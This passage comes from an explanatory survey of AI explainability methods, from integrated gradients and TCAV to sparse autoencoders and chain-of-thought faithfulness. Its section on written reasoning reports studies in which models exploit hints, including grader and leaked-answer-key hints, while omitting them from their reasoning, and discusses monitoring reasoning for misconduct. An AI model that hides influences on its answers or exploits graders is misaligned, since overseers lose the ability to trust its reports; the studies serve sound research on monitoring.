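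Their third class is a group of designs, so it overlaps with the others. For example, a network with attention still processes inputs and has representations. Their summary table also lists human evaluation under this class, although it is a way to test explanations.

### Integrated gradients

The simplest salience map shows the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. To calculate it for the loan score f = 2A + B + 2AB, we have to let A and B take any value between 0 and 1. The score rises at a rate of 2 + 2B as A increases, and 1 + 2A as B increases. At (1, 1), the gradient is 4 for income and 3 for the record. Removing one attribute at a time gives the same figures.

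Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example in which the gradient fails. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. It then multiplies the average for each feature by the distance that feature has moved:

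IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets the full credit of 1. For the loan score, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs through the points (t, t):

income: ∫₀¹ (2 + 2t) dt = 3

record: ∫₀¹ (1 + 2t) dt = 2

These are also the Shapley values for this baseline, but integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the function is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller value along the whole path from baseline to input, while Shapley values give each feature half. They admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. Their practical argument for integrated gradients is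 stronger, since the method needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations even for an image with 10,000 pixels.

They defend the method by the axioms it satisfies.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero number |
| Sensitivity (b) | A feature that never affects the output gets zero |
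| Implementation invariance | Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same explanations |
| Completeness | The numbers add up to F(x) − F(x′) |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so is its explanation |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values in both the input and the baseline get equal numbers |

The plain gradient violates sensitivity (a), as the flat example shows. Implementation invariance matters because training can arrive at different parameters for the same function, and users would not want the explanation to depend on which parameters training produced.

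The phrase "every input" causes a difficulty for yes-or-no features because it includes values between 0 and 1, which no applicant has. Suppose a second network replaces h with max(0, 2A + B − 2). It gives all four kinds of applicant the same scores as before, but integrated gradients now assign 3.33 points to income and 1.67 to the record. The axiom permits this because the two networks' scores differ at some intermediate values. At A = B = 0.75, for example, which is a point on the path, the first network gives a score of 3.25 and the second 2.75. The problem is less serious for images because pixels do take intermediate values.

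Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this claim is false as stated. The claim relies on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes costs never fall as demand rises, but a network's output can fall when a feature increases. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom that rules out negative contributions when the output never falls as the features increase. Several later proofs single out the straight-line path, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance.

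These proofs do not determine which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for pictures. As Lundstrom and colleagues explain, a black pixel then gets zero attribution whatever its effect, because it does not differ from the baseline. In a picture of a blackbird, the black pixels that make up the bird would get zero. One remedy is to average the results from a black and a white baseline.

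### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that applies gradients to a network's last convolutional layer instead of its pixels. For a class such as "dog", the method first calculates a weight αₖ for each channel k, the average gradient of the class score over all positions in that channel. It then combines the channels' grids of activations Aᵏ and discards negative values:

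map = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose one channel has an activation of 4 at the dog's ear in the top left corner, and another has activations of 2 on the grass along the bottom. If their weights for "dog" are 0.5 and −0.5, the weighted sum is 2 at the ear and −1 on the grass, so only the ear appears on the map. The map is coarse because the last layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels, and software has to enlarge it.

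Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share in the same way until it reaches the input. In the loan network, the score of 5 consists of 2 points directly from income, 1 directly from the record and 2 from h. Income and the record each add 1 to the sum inside h, so a simple rule that ignores the constant −1 splits h's 2 points equally between them. Income therefore receives 3 points in total and the record 2.

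Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation violates implementation invariance. Suppose a developer of the loan network calculates h in two steps, first g = B − 1 and then h = max(0, A + g). The output is still the same for every input. But g is 0 for our applicant, so the rule gives income both points from h, and the result changes to 4 and 1.

### Units that detect concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, examined what single units of a convolutional network represent. They assembled a large set of images with labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, which here means a channel, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. The places above the threshold form the unit's region, and they compared this with the region of each labelled concept:

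IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

A unit counts as a detector if its intersection over union (IoU) with a concept is above 0.04, and its label is the concept with the highest IoU. For example, if a unit's regions cover 3,000 pixels in the whole collection, lamps cover 2,000 and the two share 500, the IoU is 500/4,500, or about 0.11.

With the same regions, about 200 shared pixels would be enough to pass, so a "lamp detector" may respond mostly to other things. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not how networks ranked. They also asked online workers whether the labels described what units responded to. For interpretable units in the last convolutional layer of one network, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people.

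Bau and colleagues tested whether single units match more concepts than mixtures of units do. They randomly rotated the representation in that layer, which replaced each of its 256 units with a mixture of all of them. Rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it and the network would make the same predictions. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units, whereas they would have matched about as many if concepts appeared in most directions.

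Two networks can make identical predictions but differ greatly in how many of their units match a concept people can name. A match does not show that the network uses the unit to reach its output. Network dissection also misses any concept that nobody has labelled.

### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) lets users choose a concept and look for it in any direction in the space of a layer's activations. To test whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. She runs both sets through the network and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the striped side.

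The next step measures how the zebra score changes when the activations move a little in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations for picture x, and h calculates the zebra score from them. With two activations, a gradient of (3, −1) and a vector of (0.6, 0.8) give S = 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so more "stripedness" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. If S is positive for 90 of 100 pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9. Unlike a saliency map, which describes one picture, the TCAV score describes a whole class.

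The score counts only signs, so a tiny effect in 90 pictures gives the same score as a large one. Even a random collection of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep only concepts whose scores differ significantly from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) instead compares concepts' scores with those of vectors trained on random pictures alone, which are often close to 0.5 but need not equal it. *α-TCAV* (2026) warns that the sharp cut-off at zero can make scores highly variable, because a slight change in the vector can flip the sign of S when S is close to zero.

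A vector also captures whatever else the example pictures happen to share. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the three most similar pictures showed pinstripes. Sorting pictures this way is useful for finding biases in the examples, but an analyst who has labelled a vector "CEO" may be testing for suits instead of CEOs.

The success of these vectors is consistent with the rotation experiment because the classifier searches for a direction that matches a concept, and a random direction rarely does. Researchers have since used sparse autoencoders to find meaningful directions without naming the concepts first.

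### Do attention weights explain anything?

An attention mechanism calculates a weight αᵢ for each word in a text and passes on a weighted sum of the words' representations hᵢ:

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Attention weights are never negative and add up to 1. If a network that judges film reviews puts a weight of 0.8 on "terrible", a reader may take that word as the reason for a negative verdict. Gilpin and colleagues classify attention networks as explanation-producing because the weights show which information passes through the network, although developers do not train the weights to be readable.

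Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, proposed two tests of whether attention weights explain a prediction. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients or the effect of leaving a word out, and different weights should lead to different predictions. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts that Jain and Wallace found no consistent correlation between the weights and the other measures. For the second test, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output similar. They found many that emphasised entirely different words, and even randomly shuffling the weights often changed the output very little.

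This can happen because a recurrent network's representation of a word includes information about neighbouring words. If the representations of "terrible" and the next word both encode the negative sentiment, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the weighted sum. Consistent with this, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights worked better as explanations in simple networks without recurrence.

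Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in "Attention is not not Explanation" that finding other weights for a trained network does not show that a network would learn to use them. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that they had difficulty training a network with very different weights, and that the results depended on the task. They also gave the learned weights to a simpler network, which then did significantly better than it did on its own, so the weights must contain real information about the words. But on some datasets, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so attention cannot explain much there.

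Serrano and Smith tested attention weights by removing words. They often had to remove many words before the model's decision changed, although words with the highest weights generally mattered more than those with the lowest.

These results are compatible if an attention weight measures how much of a representation is passed on, not how later layers use it. A representation with a weight of 0.8 has little effect on the output if the next layer barely uses it. Consistent with this reading, *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites evidence that the product of each weight and its gradient predicts a word's importance better than the weight alone.

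The dispute also shows how easily researchers confuse faithfulness with plausibility. A faithful explanation of the newsgroup classifier would have highlighted "Posting", which no reader would consider a reason to classify a message as atheist. Yet *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that faithful weights would fall mostly on the words relevant to the decision and so would seem plausible to people.

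*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side of the debate over whether attention weights explain a network's output has definitive theoretical support. Until that changes, it is safer to treat the weights as a partial record of processing than to call the network self-explaining.

### Methods that change class

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues extended Gilpin and colleagues' three classes in their second taxonomy, and reported where some methods from one scheme fall in the other.

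| Method | Class by architecture | Class by question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency maps for images | Feature relevance, convolutional | Processing, salience mapping |
| Relevance propagation for the sentiment of texts | Feature relevance, recurrent | Processing, salience mapping |
| Rules from a reverse-engineered network | Simplification, multi-layer | Processing, decision trees |
| Concept activation vectors | Simplification, multi-layer | Representation, vectors |

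The first two methods both assign a number to each part of the input, and the architecture scheme separates them only because one group of researchers worked with images and the other with text. The last two share an architecture class but have little in common. Extracted rules imitate the network, and a user can apply them to a new case. A concept vector can't predict anything by itself, so "simplification" describes it poorly. "Multi-layer" is no better, since Kim and colleagues tested their method on convolutional networks.

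The question scheme classifies concept vectors better, but not perfectly, because the vector describes a representation while the TCAV score concerns processing, since it measures how that representation affects the output.

### What transformers changed

Both schemes date from before transformers became the usual architecture for language. A transformer relies on attention and has no recurrent memory. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each one like a word, so it does not need convolution. The survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues mentions transformers only in passing, among the hybrids. Its recurrent branch, which covered most work on language in 2019, therefore does not cover today's language models, and its convolutional branch no longer covers all image classifiers.

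Gilpin and colleagues' "attention-based" category also no longer distinguishes networks that are easier to explain from the rest, because every transformer uses attention. Their two questions, about processing and representation, still apply to any network with layers.

Some methods transferred easily to transformers. Integrated gradients, for example, needs only a model's gradients. Relevance propagation, however, needed new rules. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes a version that follows relevance through the attention layers and skip connections while trying to preserve total relevance. This version was necessary because an image patch can receive a lot of attention without being important for the final class.

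Grad-CAM is harder to transfer to vision transformers because they have no convolutional channels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, split into patches of 16 by 16, becomes a list of 196 patches, usually with one extra entry that collects information for the classification. To draw a heatmap, a developer has to remove that entry and arrange the rest in a 14 by 14 grid. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies six places in each transformer block where a developer could take the activations. Later layers mix information between patches, so the numbers stored for a dog's ear may partly describe its tail. The paper found 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or similar methods to vision transformers, and most did not fully explain how they had adapted the methods. Two heatmaps labelled "Grad-CAM" may therefore show different quantities, and readers often cannot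 tell which quantity they are seeing.

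## Language models and mechanistic interpretability

An image classifier returns a single label, whereas a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from everything before it. An answer of 300 tokens therefore contains 300 predictions, and a patient could not learn from a heatmap for each one why the answer recommends surgery.

A language model can write an explanation of its own answer, which a tree ensemble cannot do. Many researchers now try to work out what happens inside the network step by step, instead of asking which inputs mattered. Neither development fits the older categories of explanation methods well, because those categories suit short outputs and separate explanation programs.

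### Taxonomies made for language models

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early taxonomy, sorts explanation methods by how developers adapt a model to a task. Developers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples, or describe the task in a prompt. The taxonomy then divides each branch into local and global explanations. But one model can belong to both branches, because companies fine-tune assistants such as GPT-4 on human feedback and users then prompt them.

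*Towards Transparent AI* (2025) sorts explanation methods by the architecture of the language model they explain, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues did for older networks. Encoder-only models mainly analyse text, decoder-only models generate it from left to right, and encoder-decoder models turn one text into another. Nearly all of today's chatbots are decoder-only, so most of the models people now want explained fall into one group.

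*Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts explanation methods by scope and includes retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering, among local explanations. A retrieved document shows what information was available to the model, but not whether the model used it. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) groups methods by how they derive an explanation and notes that its groups overlap. Integrated gradients, for example, could belong to both "gradient-based attribution" and "feature attribution".

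The other three taxonomies classify methods by how far they reach into the model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates analyzing a model post hoc from building one to be interpretable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that observe only inputs and outputs, look for human concepts inside the model, or reconstruct its algorithms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar groups but orders them by the evidence they provide, from correlation to causation. This criterion is the most useful for readers who want to know what conclusion a method can support.

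| Taxonomy | Criterion | Main groups |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | How developers adapt the model | Fine-tuning, prompting |
| *Towards Transparent AI* | Architecture | Encoder-only, decoder-only, encoder-decoder |
| *Explainability of Large Language Models* | Scope | Local, global |
| *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* | How the method derives the explanation | Attention, gradients, feature attribution, examples |
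| Gao and colleagues | Whether interpretable parts take part in the computation | Post-hoc, intrinsic |
| *Agentic Large Language Models* | What the method examines | Behavioural, concept-based, mechanistic |
| Barez and colleagues | Kind of evidence | Behavioural, input attribution, concept-based, mechanistic |

### What makes interpretability mechanistic

According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020. He wanted to distinguish his work on image networks from saliency maps. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition, which compares the work to turning a compiled program back into code people can read.

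Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it discovers causal mechanisms inside a network. In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's activations or weights qualifies. In its two cultural senses, the term refers either to work by a particular community that grew out of AI safety research or to interpretability research in general. A reader can infer little from the cultural senses about what a paper has shown.

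The small network that reproduces the bank's loan score illustrates the technical dispute. Its hidden unit h adds two points for applicants with both a steady income (A) and a clean record (B). Suppose the network also has a spare unit, u = max(0, A − B), that doesn't affect the score. A probe, a classifier trained to read information from activations, could learn from u which applicants have a steady income but missed payments. That finding is mechanistic in the broad sense, but it doesn't reveal a cause of the score, because setting u to 0 changes nobody's score. Setting h to 0 lowers the score of an applicant with both attributes from 5 to 3, which shows that h is a cause.

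Barez and colleagues require a mechanistic study to examine a model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on those internals. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which an explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities in it, trace a continuous causal chain and make testable predictions. Some researchers want a complete causal path from input to output, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most early work in the field. Barez and colleagues' two requirements are easier to apply because a reader can check whether a paper reports an intervention.

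### More concepts than units

Researchers would like each unit in a network to stand for one concept, but many units respond to several unrelated ones. Such units are called polysemantic. Mechanistic research therefore looks for "features", a word that here means internal representations of concepts and not entries in the input. The usual assumption is that a feature is a direction in the space of activations, so that a layer's activations h are approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

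h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a direction and each α is the strength of that feature in the current text. The superposition hypothesis adds that a layer holds more features than it has units. For example, two units can represent three concepts if their directions are evenly spaced around a circle:

cooking = (1, 0), law = (−0.5, 0.87), football = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read the strength of a concept, one multiplies the activations by its direction, adds the results and discards negative values.

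| Concepts in the text | Activations of the two units | Cooking | Law | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking and law | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A concept that is active alone can be read at full strength, two active together can each be read at half strength, and all three together cancel out. Superposition therefore uses units efficiently when concepts rarely occur together. It also makes the units polysemantic. The first unit, for example, is positive for cooking and negative for both law and football.

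Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Lecomte and colleagues showed that polysemantic units can arise even when a network has enough units for all its features. Other studies have found representations that don't correspond to single directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are mixtures of features, researchers need a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that they train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns the activations h into a long list of feature strengths z, and its decoder D tries to rebuild h from that list. Training minimises the average, over many activations, of

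‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute feature strengths multiplied by λ, which controls how strongly the loss penalizes using features.

The penalty is necessary because several lists can rebuild the same activations. In the example above, the three directions sum to zero, so (1, 0) can be rebuilt from one unit of cooking, or from two units of cooking plus one each of law and football. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is λ for the shorter list and 4λ for the longer one, so training favours the shorter.

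The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate features. If only cooking is present, with true strength 1, the autoencoder chooses the strength a that minimises (1 − a)² + λa. For λ = 0.2, this gives a = 0.9, which is a tenth too low. A variant, the top-k autoencoder, avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths, but someone has to choose k. With k = 1 and these three directions, it could not represent a text about both cooking and law.

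Researchers have extracted millions of features from language models in this way. The features are unlabeled, so a person or another language model proposes a label for each one based on the texts that activate it most strongly. OpenAI tested such labels on single neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. As Zhao and colleagues recount, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron and then used it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to new text. More than 1,000 descriptions scored well, but a description can score well even if the neuron has no effect on the model's output.

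Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may have no causal role. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for animals might not activate when a text mentions dogs because a separate dog feature activates instead, so an inactive animal feature would not prove that the text contains no animals.

### Circuits and attribution graphs

A circuit describes how a model uses the information that its features represent. Formally, a circuit is part of the network's computational graph. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges show how information flows between them.

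The best-known circuit uses a pair of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. Olsson and colleagues found that such pairs help a model continue a repeated sequence. In "ABABA", one head records at each position which token came just before, so each B carries the information that it follows an A. At the final A, a second head, called the induction head, attends to the earlier Bs because they carry that information. The model can then predict B.

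Saphra and Wiegreffe use this finding to show how much a circuit can leave out. A full account would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeating two-token pattern and how attending to the earlier B leads it to predict B again.

Some circuit researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a skill across a collection of examples. Others trace how features produce the answer to one prompt, which gives a local explanation. A circuit for a skill falls between local and global because it covers many outputs but only one kind of behaviour.

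Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic build a substitute for part of a language model from interpretable features. They then draw an attribution graph of how the words in a single prompt activate features, which activate further features and finally produce the output. According to *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026), they report interpretable graphs for only about 35% of prompts. The graphs also contain large "error nodes" for computation that the features do not capture, and features that are inactive or that suppress others are hard to show.

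The method does not model attention. For the sequence "ABABA", its graph could show that information moved from B to the final A, but not how the induction head came to attend to B. Most circuit methods also explain only one output token at a time, so a 300-token answer would need 300 graphs.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which relates a model's internal activations to words the model might write later. The Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's activations into a score for each token using the model's final step. The logit lens assumes that all layers represent information in the same way, and its results for early layers are often unreadable.

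The Jacobian lens first measures how a small change in the activations of layer ℓ would change those of the final layer, at the same position and later ones. It averages these effects over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the usual conversion into token scores, which produces a ranked list of words.

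Averaging over prompts separates directions that generally make a word more likely from those that do so only in a specific prompt. Suppose that moving the activations in one direction raises the score for "done" by 5 in one prompt out of ten and has no effect in the others, while moving them in another direction raises it by 2 in all ten. The average increases are 0.5 and 2, so the lens associates "done" mainly with the second direction.

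When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, it only counted, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done". When they suppressed the representations that the lens identifies, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. This intervention matters because the lens always returns a list of words, whether or not the model uses what they describe.

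The lens is approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares its subject to the part of brain activity that people can describe and control, but takes no position on subjective experience.

A model can readily use a word and still give an inaccurate account of itself. Barez and colleagues review evidence on whether models have special access to their own workings. Models sometimes detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations. However, Song and colleagues found that models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models' temperatures. Barez and colleagues see self-explanation as a continuation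 of systems such as MYCIN, although a language model, unlike MYCIN, has no rule to display.

### Post-hoc methods that aim at transparency

Mechanistic interpretability is post-hoc because it examines a trained model, but it also addresses the question Lipton associated with transparency, "how does the model work?" The usual first division, between transparency and post-hoc explanation, therefore combines two separate questions, when an explanation is produced and what it describes. The scheme by Gilpin and colleagues accommodates mechanistic interpretability more easily, since features belong under representation and circuits under processing.

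Gao and colleagues try to preserve the division between intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability with a causal test. They call a model intrinsically interpretable if its interpretable parts are used to compute the output, so that changing them changes the output. A sparse autoencoder is normally outside that computation and only approximates the model's activations, so they class it as post-hoc. They classify intrinsic designs by five principles.

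| Principle | What developers build in | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Operations that people can inspect | Additive models | Less expressive, less efficient to train |
| Concept alignment | Internal variables that stand for known concepts | Concept bottleneck models | The chosen concepts may omit useful information |
| Representational decomposability | Separate parts for separate meanings | Backpack models, which store several meanings of each word | Keeping the parts separate without losing flexibility |
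| Explicit modularisation | Specialised modules and a router that selects among them | Mixture of experts | Routing complicates training |
| Latent sparsity induction | Training that discourages unnecessary activity | Penalties on the number of active parts | Too much sparsity can harm performance |

Changing a unit in an ordinary black box can also change its output, so this test distinguishes the designs from black boxes only if someone has already shown that their parts are interpretable. In a mixture of experts, an observer can see which module handled an input, but the module may still be opaque.

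Parts on the computational path may also be only some of the causes of the output. Suppose a loan model uses two named concepts, steady income and clean record, and an unlabelled side channel. Changing either concept changes the score, but the side channel could carry information about the applicant's neighbourhood. Gao and colleagues accept such hybrids as intrinsic but acknowledge that the explanation then only partly matches the computation.

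Mechanistic research could make a trained model more decomposable by giving meaning to its internal parts, but a large model would still not be simulatable, because nobody could work through millions of features by hand.

### Written reasoning and the hints it leaves out

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. Unlike an explanation written after the answer, these steps become part of the model's input as it continues, so they can influence the answer. However, they may omit other influences, in which case the text is at best a justification.

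*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) notes that researchers usually detect gaps between a model's stated and internal reasoning from inconsistent behaviour, since they cannot easily read the internal reasoning. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether river X is longer than river Y and when asked whether Y is longer than X, and give a fluent argument each time.

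In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more controlled test, which Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model's written reasoning mentioned a hint that had influenced its answer. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning tended to be longer when it omitted the hint. When reinforcement learning (training by reward) led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

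Young applied the design to 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, Young counted it as influenced. The measure is

rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as relying on the hint in 7,161 of the 10,276 influenced answers (69.7%). The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. Young also used another classifier, which first searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

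| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
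| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The remaining hint, which always put the wrong answer first, rarely influenced the models, and Young left it out of this comparison.

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other, probably because the keyword search accepted any reasoning that mentioned a professor's view, while Claude Sonnet 4 assessed whether the answer depended on it. The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B is seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, at 68.3%, but first with the other classifier, at 98.9%. Conclusions about which model or hint is worst are therefore much less certain than the finding that models often omit influences.

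DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. This doesn't show that reasoning has become more faithful, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the company serving the model may have updated it. Some models may also have switched to the hinted answer by chance, since Young ran each question without a hint only once. These cases would count as omissions and make the rates slightly too low.

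Users often see the final answer but not the reasoning before it. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. The figures fit that interpretation, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, and the count doesn't show whether answers omit the hint more often than other details.

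All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so reasoning that defended a wrong answer without mentioning the hint usually failed as both an explanation and a justification. A correct solution to a logic puzzle that came with a helpful hint can be a good justification, since anyone can check the logic, but it fails as an explanation if it leaves out the model's reliance on the hint. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles with hints and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

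For some tasks, developers can make a model's written steps produce the answer. In a method by Lyu and colleagues, a language model translates the question into a computer program, and running the program gives the answer. The program faithfully explains the calculation, but not why the model translated the question as it did. The method works only for questions that a program can express.

Baker and colleagues argue that written reasoning can help people monitor a model even when the reasoning is not fully faithful. People looking for misconduct need the text to reveal it often enough to be useful, not to account completely for every answer. But text that reveals no misconduct is only weak evidence that there was none, because models also leave hints that changed their answers out of their written reasoning.

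## Testing whether an explanation is accurate and useful

Researchers test an explanation's accuracy mostly by computation, but they can test its usefulness only with people. For example, counting the hints that a model's written reasoning omits tests whether the reasoning is accurate, but doesn't show whether reading it helps anyone decide when to rely on the model.

### Three levels of evaluation

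Doshi-Velez and Kim classify evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

| Level | Who does what | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users do the real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations | Expensive and difficult to run well |
| Human-grounded | People, often without expertise, do a simplified task | Volunteers predict a model's output from an explanation | The simplified task may omit what matters in practice |
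| Functionally-grounded | A program calculates a measure, without any people | A program counts the rules in a model | The measure may not reflect what people need |

Application-grounded evaluation measures success at the task itself. A system that gives homework hints, for example, should improve students' results on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to compare the system's explanations with ones written by people, which are harder to beat than no explanation.

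Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tasks for human-grounded evaluation. Participants can choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. The first task shows which explanation people find convincing, and the other two show whether people have understood the model. Evaluations at the same level can therefore measure different concepts.

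Functionally-grounded evaluation suits new methods and cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly for measures that earlier studies with people have validated. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) uses the same label for measures of how well an explanation reflects the model. This differs from measuring how short an explanation is, since a list of three rules can still be wrong about the model. According to the survey, researchers in language processing rarely run application-grounded evaluations because they take a long time and each applies to only one application.

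### Deletion tests

Removing an important feature should change the output. Deletion tests remove features and compare the resulting changes with the numbers in an attribution. For example, under the loan score f = 2A + B + 2AB, the applicant with both a steady income (A) and a clean record (B) scores 5. Her score falls by 4 if she loses the income, by 3 if she loses the clean record, and by 5 if she loses both.

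One could require each feature's score to equal the effect of removing that feature alone, or require the scores to add up to the effect of removing all the features. Which attribution is best depends on which requirement is used.

| Income and record | Total error against single removals | Error against the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 and 2 (Shapley values) | 2 | 0 |
| 3.5 and 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

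The two errors add up to at least 2 for any pair of attributions. The tests conflict because the formula contains an interaction term. If the formula were 2A + B, removing A, B or both would lower the output by 2, 1 and 3 respectively, and a single attribution would pass both tests. A researcher who reports that Shapley values fail a test of single removals has therefore found an interaction in the model, not a mistake in the calculation.

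When a model has many features, researchers usually remove them one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and plot the model's output. They consider an explanation better if the output falls more steeply at the start. Our applicant's score falls from 5 to 1 to 0 if income is removed first, and from 5 to 2 to 0 if the record is removed first. This test uses only the order of the features, so an explanation that gives income 4 and the record 3 gets the same rating as one that gives them 3 and 2.

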